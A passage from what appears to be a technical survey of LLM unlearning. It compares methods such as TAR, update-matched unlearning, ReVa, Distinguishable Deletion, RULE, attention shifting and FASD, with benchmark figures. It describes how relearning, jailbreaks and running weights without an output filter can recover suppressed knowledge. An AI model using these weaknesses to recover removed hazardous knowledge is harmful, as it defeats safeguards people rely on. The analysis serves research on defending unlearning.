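$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds an unrelated task to the unlearning process and penalizes the model if training on that task would move its weights in a new direction. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates later fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's hidden states to bring back the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to suppress it.

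Fan and colleagues found that adding SAM or IRM to NPO, or using TAR, improved resistance to both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning. Unlearning with IRM had used the same mathematics dataset as the later fine-tuning, so its resistance there is less surprising than its resistance to fine-tuning on film reviews and sentence pairs, which it hadn't used. LAT didn't consistently improve on RMU. The LAT model's loss varied unevenly as its weights changed, which suggests that LAT protected the model only against changes close to those used in training.

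This success may again be partly due to damage to the models. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR all had entailment scores of 0.00 on written biology answers, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing, and TAR had also lost general writing ability. In tests with Deeb and Roger's split, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that SAM's gains were inconsistent and often came with reduced general ability.

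Li, Tao and colleagues address a related problem. A model may resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Suppose a company downloads a model that has forgotten Oduya and wants to train it for customer support. The defence should keep her biography from returning but still let the model learn the new task. Tests of earlier defences typically measure retained abilities before any later fine-tuning, so they can miss a loss in the ability to learn.

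Their method, update-matched unlearning, starts from an unlearned model with weights $\theta_0$. It fine-tunes a copy of the defended model on some forgotten answers and records the change in the weights, $\Delta$. It then applies the same change to the defended model and to the undefended one, and minimizes

$$\ell_f(\theta+\Delta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x;\theta_0+\Delta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x;\theta+\Delta)\big)\Big]$$

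The first term suppresses the forgotten answers after the update. The second term keeps the defended model's retained answers close to those of the undefended model after the same update. Comparing with $\theta_0$ without the update would penalize every change in the retained answers, including useful learning. The developer also briefly trains several saved versions on new tasks and uses the results to choose which one to release.

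The method reduced recovery on the unlearning benchmarks TOFU and FaithUn by roughly 30 percentage points when the later fine-tuning used a tenth of the forget set, and by about 10 points when the fine-tuning was benign. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. When the researchers left the update out of the comparison model, recovery stayed about as low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of the model without the defence. A relearning test alone would have shown little difference between the two versions.

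## What the model says when asked, and methods that combine erasure with refusal

A user who asks an unlearned model about Maren Oduya's mother sees the reply but not what knowledge remains in the weights. Gu and colleagues tested whether nine unlearning methods produce a model that says it lacks the forgotten knowledge and still says so when asked again. None met all of the study's criteria. Several newer methods try to combine the two paradigms by erasing the knowledge and making the system refuse questions about it.

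### Measuring whether a model admits ignorance

The main tests used Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology questions. The nine methods were IDK+AP, ME+GD, RMU, BLUR (here an extension of RMU), GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of GradDiff and NPO with sharpness-aware minimization.

Gu and colleagues call a reply about forgotten material dishonest if the model confidently reproduces the knowledge, makes up a substitute, or admits uncertainty and then drops the admission after a mild follow-up. Eldan and Russinovich deliberately used invented replacements for Harry Potter content, which are dishonest by this definition.

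The rejection rate is the share of about 1,200 open questions that the model refuses or says it can't answer. A program finds these replies by searching for phrases such as "I don't know". GPT-4.1-mini checked 4,000 replies and agreed with 87.6% of the refusals the program found. The program found 90.6% of the refusals GPT-4.1-mini identified.

After each refusal comes a follow-up: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model may answer only "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" or a fresh refusal counts as standing by the first reply. The two-round rejection rate is then

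$$\text{RR2R}=\text{RR}\times\frac{\text{refusals that the model stands by}}{\text{refusals in the first round}}$$

where RR is the rejection rate. A model that refuses 60 of 100 questions and stands by 45 of those refusals has a two-round rate of 45%.

The follow-up doesn't repeat the biology question, so it can't show whether an insistent user would get the answer. It also favours a model that tends to say "Yes" to everything.

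### How each family fails

The gradient-ascent methods did the most damage. The original model answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly, while the NPO and GradDiff models each answered 53 correctly. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of its heart risks, the NPO model produced repetitive, abnormal tokens.

In multiple-choice tests, most of the gradient-ascent models nevertheless often chose "I don't know" when Gu and colleagues added it as a fifth option. The researchers then replaced that option's text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", and kept it in the same position. After unlearning with NPO, a second model chose the irrelevant sentence about as often as "I don't know" (71.12% and 71.01% of the time).

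With the options shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65%. Random choice among five options would give 20% each. The original model chose them 9.87% and 3.69% of the time, so it distinguished between them better than the NPO model did. A preference for the last position may also explain why Reisizadeh and colleagues saw an NPO model choose a similar option more than 90% of the time.

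On the second model, NPO with sharpness-aware minimization averaged 57.14% over seven prompt layouts, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points. A model would get exactly these figures by always choosing the fifth option in four layouts and never in the other three, which suggests that the choice can be quite mechanical.

RMU and ME+GD preserved far more general ability, but the resulting models rarely refused to answer. The RMU model refused 1.36% of the biology questions and the ME+GD model 3.58%, compared with 1.85% for the original. The rates stayed low even when the prompt told the model to refuse if it was unsure. When asked about Vioxx, the RMU model made up a description of the drug.

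IDK+AP had the opposite problem on Zephyr-7B, where the model often refused but still picked the right options. It did worse on the second model, where accuracy was 70.70%, almost the same as the original 71.09%, and the model refused only 15.01% of the questions. The model maintained about a third of those refusals, giving a two-round rate of 5.3%, compared with 5.6% for the original model. Refusal training therefore brought no improvement by this measure.

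### Whether "dishonest" is the right word

Lying normally means asserting something the speaker believes to be false. Repeated tokens aren't assertions, so "broken" describes the NPO model better than "dishonest". Choosing the fifth option because of its position isn't a claim about knowledge either.

An invented description of Vioxx is false and could hurt someone who relies on it. But if RMU has made the correct information unavailable to the model, the description doesn't contradict any information the model can use, and "hallucination" is a more accurate word than "dishonesty". The retrained model would also guess, so a method that imitates retraining perfectly can still count as dishonest under the definition used by Gu and colleagues. This is a reason to treat honesty as a separate goal and not to take dishonesty as evidence that erasure failed.

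"Dishonest" fits IDK+AP best, because a model can write that it doesn't know a fact and still rank the right answer first. But the refusals in Gu and colleagues' training data included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which describes a policy rather than a lack of knowledge. If someone then asks whether the model is sure it doesn't know, "No" may be the truthful reply, but the test counts it as abandoning the refusal. Some of IDK+AP's apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the follow-up question.

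### ReVa

To make a model admit ignorance after RMU, Gu and colleagues developed refusal-vector alignment (ReVa). It keeps RMU's loss but replaces the random vector with one taken from the model's own refusals:

1. The developer unlearns the material with RMU.
2. The unlearned model reads 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has, with an instruction to admit uncertainty. The developer records its hidden states just before each reply and averages them at each layer to get a vector $r$.
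3. Up to 150 further training steps move the hidden states for forget-set text towards $r$, while a retain loss on Wikitext protects other knowledge.

The target is $0.8\,r$, and layer 18 of 32 worked best. $r$ is an average of states rather than a difference between refusing and answering states, so it also contains whatever else the 20 prompts share, including their long instruction. Training took about 6 minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

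The obvious alternative is RMU+IDK, which fine-tunes the RMU model on refusals. The table compares both methods with the models they start from.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused after two rounds | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU+IDK | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
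| RMU+ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU+IDK and RMU+ReVa initially refused almost equally often, but RMU+ReVa maintained far more of its refusals. BLUR+ReVa's result looks nearly perfect, although a tendency to answer "Yes" may explain part of it. BLUR+ReVa also scored highest on another test that counts "Yes" as success, in which the model is asked whether its own earlier answer was reasonable.

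A longer test on ReVa used reworded follow-up questions instead of a yes-or-no question. The rejection rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 51.52% in the second and 25.49% in the fifth, so someone who keeps asking will usually get an answer, whether true or invented.

ReVa depends on the RMU step. Without it, the model refused only 2.43% of questions and its biology accuracy stayed at 64.73%. Gu and colleagues call this superficial refusal, though the model hardly refused. When RMU was applied first, accuracy was 30.56%, not far above guessing. The ReVa model's tendency to admit ignorance didn't carry over to multiple-choice questions, where it chose "I don't know" less than 10% of the time.

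The evidence shows that ReVa changes the model's answer, but it doesn't show that ReVa removes more knowledge than RMU. In other experiments, relearning brought back most of what RMU had suppressed. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test ReVa against relearning and that all their unlearning experiments used one benchmark, WMDP.

### Distinguishable Deletion

Yang and colleagues leave the refusal to software that checks the model's output. Their approach, Distinguishable Deletion, trains the model so that forgotten and retained material differ on a score called free energy. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the energy of a next-token prediction (at a temperature setting of 1) is

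$$E=-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

A high logit on any token makes the energy low. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has an answer and high energy as a sign that it has none.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, and after "Her mother was a" the original model gives "lighthouse" a logit of 10 and the other words 2, 1 and 0. The energy is about −10.0. To decide how far to raise it, the method calculates the energy from only the lower half of the original logits (1 and 0), which is about −1.3. For retained text, it uses the upper half instead. Writing these two margins as $m^u$ and $m^r$, the energy loss is

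$$\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\sum_t\max\big(m_t^u-E_t,\,0\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\sum_t\max\big(E_t-m_t^r,\,0\big)^2$$

Training combines it with cross-entropy on the retain set. The energy for Oduya's answer must rise to −1.3, while the energy for Tobias Renck's must stay low.

When someone uses the model, the software averages the highest token energies in the reply. If the average exceeds a threshold halfway between the typical forget and retain margins, the software replaces the reply with a prewritten refusal. If Renck's margin were −10.0, the threshold would be about −5.7.

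The energy loss doesn't guarantee that the fact is gone. Lowering all four logits by 8.7 would raise the energy to −1.3 and satisfy the forget loss, but it would leave every probability unchanged, with "lighthouse" still above 99.9%. The software would refuse the question, but anyone running the weights without the software could still get the answer.

The experiments suggest that training usually does more than add a filter on written replies. On Zephyr-7B, WMDP accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7% in biology and from 39.2% to 27.4% in cybersecurity. Multiple-choice scoring doesn't use written replies, so such a filter can't explain the drop. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 52.6%.

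On TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B, the software detected all the forget-set questions, even under a jailbreak attack. A separate detector scored 96.8% without the attack and 95.6% with it. The replies to forget-set questions scored 8.68 for quality with a language model as judge, compared with 7.28 for DPO and 0.26 for RMU. Prewritten refusals have a natural advantage in this comparison.

Yang and colleagues also report little loss of performance after relearning on TOFU. They attribute this to stable energy scores, which keep the refusals working. The result is therefore evidence for the detector as much as for erasure. A stronger test of erasure would score the relearned model's replies with the detector switched off.

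### RULE

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model which questions to refuse. It is unrelated to Reisizadeh and colleagues' defence against repeated sampling, which is also called RULE.

The developer first fine-tunes the model on refusals to a small part of the forget set. Without this step, the model would refuse too rarely for the later training to have more than a few refusals to reward. GPT-4o-mini then writes boundary questions by replacing the person in each forget-set question with someone the model should still discuss. For example, a question about Stephen King might become one about J.K. Rowling.

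In the main stage, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward is

$$
r(x,y)=\begin{cases}
\tfrac12[\text{refuses}]+\tfrac12[\text{names the subject}] & \text{for a forget-set question}\\[4pt]
\tfrac12[\text{does not refuse}]+\tfrac12[\text{ROUGE-L}>\tau] & \text{for a boundary question}
\end{cases}
$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ROUGE condition compares the answer with the original model's answer. If the question is about Oduya's mother, four possible replies earn these rewards:

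| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| "I can't discuss Maren Oduya." | 1 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.5 |
| "Maren Oduya's mother was a lighthouse keeper." | 0.5 |
| "Her mother was a lighthouse keeper." | 0 |

A plain refusal and a complete leak can therefore receive the same reward. The best reply is still a refusal that names Oduya, but the reward includes no check for whether the forgotten fact appears.

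Zhang and colleagues tested the method on RWKU, a benchmark about real people, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, so lower is better in the first three columns. GRPO and Reinforce++ are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Retained neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
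| Original | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| SimNPO | 42.1 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 76.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 77.1 | 43.0 | 51.2 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 20.2 | 12.6 | 35.0 | 64.2 |

Refusal fine-tuning alone barely affected fill-in-the-blank questions, which fits the earlier concern that a refusal-trained model may still complete "Her mother was a". Reinforcement learning largely fixed that weakness, using only about 12% of the forget set and boundary data equal to 8% of the usual retain set. But on adversarial questions, RULE did no better than NPO, and its overlap with GRPO was more than twice as high as on direct questions.

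The boundary questions were essential. Replacing them with unmatched questions about another person lowered the average score on retained neighbours from 73.7 to 23.6, because the model refused almost everything. With matched questions, the model had to use the name to decide whether to refuse.

RULE's replies were also the most natural. With GRPO, they received an average score of 89.1 from a judge for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness, against 72.8 for the best version of NPO. But RULE's retention was lower than NPO's, so the claim of "Pareto optimality" means only that no other tested method was better at both forgetting and retention. The results show that the model's answers changed, but they don't establish that it lost the facts, because a refusal lowers word overlap either way. The overlap that remained under adversarial questioning suggests that some knowledge was still accessible.

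### Attention shifting

A model can also stop giving an answer because training has changed which words it draws on. At each layer, attention determines how much information each token takes from earlier tokens, using weights that add up to 1. The method in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lowers the weights on words that carry the fact to be forgotten.

To find those words, it masks each token in turn and measures how much the uncertainty of the prediction changes. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the new target is

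$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}(1-\lambda I_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}(1-\lambda I_k)}$$

where $I_j$ is 1 for an important token and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of suppression. Suppose a token gives "mother" 0.6 of its attention and all other words 0.4. With $\lambda=0.9$, the share for "mother" falls to $0.06/0.46$, or about 0.13.

Training moves the model's attention towards these targets on the forget set and slightly strengthens attention to important words on the retain set. It changes only adapters with about 12 million weights. The method is untargeted because it specifies an attention pattern but no answer, although some of its outputs resemble refusals. For example, when asked where the fictitious author Evelyn Desmet was born, the model replied "Nobody knows." This sounds like an admission of ignorance, but it falsely claims that no one has the answer, which is Brussels.

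Tan and colleagues tested the method by removing five TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. Overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.16, and accuracy on neighbouring authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76. Forget quality was 0.17, above the usual pass mark of 0.05 but below the 0.89 of the method that scored best on this measure. The forgotten tokens stayed out of the five most likely predictions 97% of the time, compared with 47% for that method.

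GPT-4 classified none of the replies as reproducing a forgotten fact or containing a hallucination. But only coherent false statements counted as hallucinations, so unfinished or garbled answers didn't. For example, one printed reply to a question about an author's birth stops after "Jaime was born on". When the researchers reworded the questions or added noise, the hallucination rate rose to between 5% and 7%.

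Tan and colleagues describe the result as suppression of behaviour rather than complete erasure, and acknowledge that fine-tuning on the forgotten data can restore the behaviour. Keeping a token out of the most likely predictions is stronger evidence of unlearning than a refusal alone, because the fact is harder to recover by sampling several answers, but it doesn't show that the fact has been removed from the weights.

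### Separate losses for forgetting and refusing

The same problem arises in multimodal models, which read images as well as text, when a user shows the model a photograph of someone and asks for the person's name. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), a method meant to produce "honest ignorance". The model should lose the fact, say that the information is unavailable, and still answer other questions. FASD trains these behaviours with separate losses.

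The knowledge loss is token-level NPO, applied only to the words that contain the fact, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood".

For the refusal loss, the model generates its own reply to a forget-set question. A frozen copy of the original model, with a prompt stating that the information is unavailable, provides a target distribution for each next token. Because the copy retains the answer, it may assign a high probability to "Norwood" if the reply already contains "Jasper". The method therefore removes such tokens from the target and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

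For questions the trained model should still answer, the retain loss also uses the frozen copy, but with the correct answer in the frozen copy's prompt. The trained model learns to match the frozen copy's predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested FASD on MLLMU-Bench, which contains fictitious people with facial images and biographies. After the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 5% of these people, its multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set fell from 61.67% to 5.00%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the low figure could come from refusals. They therefore ran another test that required the model to choose an option.

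In that test, the correct answer ranked first 15.83% of the time, second 30.00%, third 30.00% and last 24.17%. Its average rank was 2.63, close to the 2.5 expected from random ordering. Always picking the option at the same rank would be right at most 30% of the time, which could easily happen by chance. With an older method that steers the model towards refusal, the model still gave the right answer 45.83% of the time when it couldn't refuse.

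The ablations show how the losses interact. Refusal quality is a judge's score with a maximum of 5.

| Version | Forced-choice accuracy on forgotten people | Refusal quality | Accuracy on retained people | Retained questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8% | 4.42 | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| No knowledge loss | 50.0% | 4.10 | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| No refusal loss | 58.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% | 0.0% |
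| No masking of the fact | 21.7% | 4.50 | 57.0% | 0.4% |
| No retain loss | 8.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% | 100.0% |

Without the knowledge loss, the model refused well but still chose the right answer half the time. It chose the right answer even more often when trained without the refusal loss, although its written replies rarely revealed the fact. The knowledge loss alone therefore wasn't enough to remove the preference for the right answer, and the two losses are less independent than the method's description suggests.

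The forced-choice results are better evidence of forgetting than a refusal rate, but they don't extend evenly to new questions. On a separate forgetting test that wasn't used in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 60.83% to 40.00%. The overlap between its written answers and the correct ones fell only slightly, from 0.354 to 0.329. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that overlap rose from 0.319 to 0.348.

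Chen and colleagues also tried rewording the questions, adding random text, using jailbreaks and starting the reply with the answer. None of these attacks recovered the forgotten information on the original forget set, but they change only the prompt, so they don't test whether fine-tuning would restore it. As with attention shifting, the training changes only an adapter, and Chen and colleagues switch it off to get the frozen copy. A developer who published the adapter and the original weights as separate files would therefore also publish the forgotten facts.
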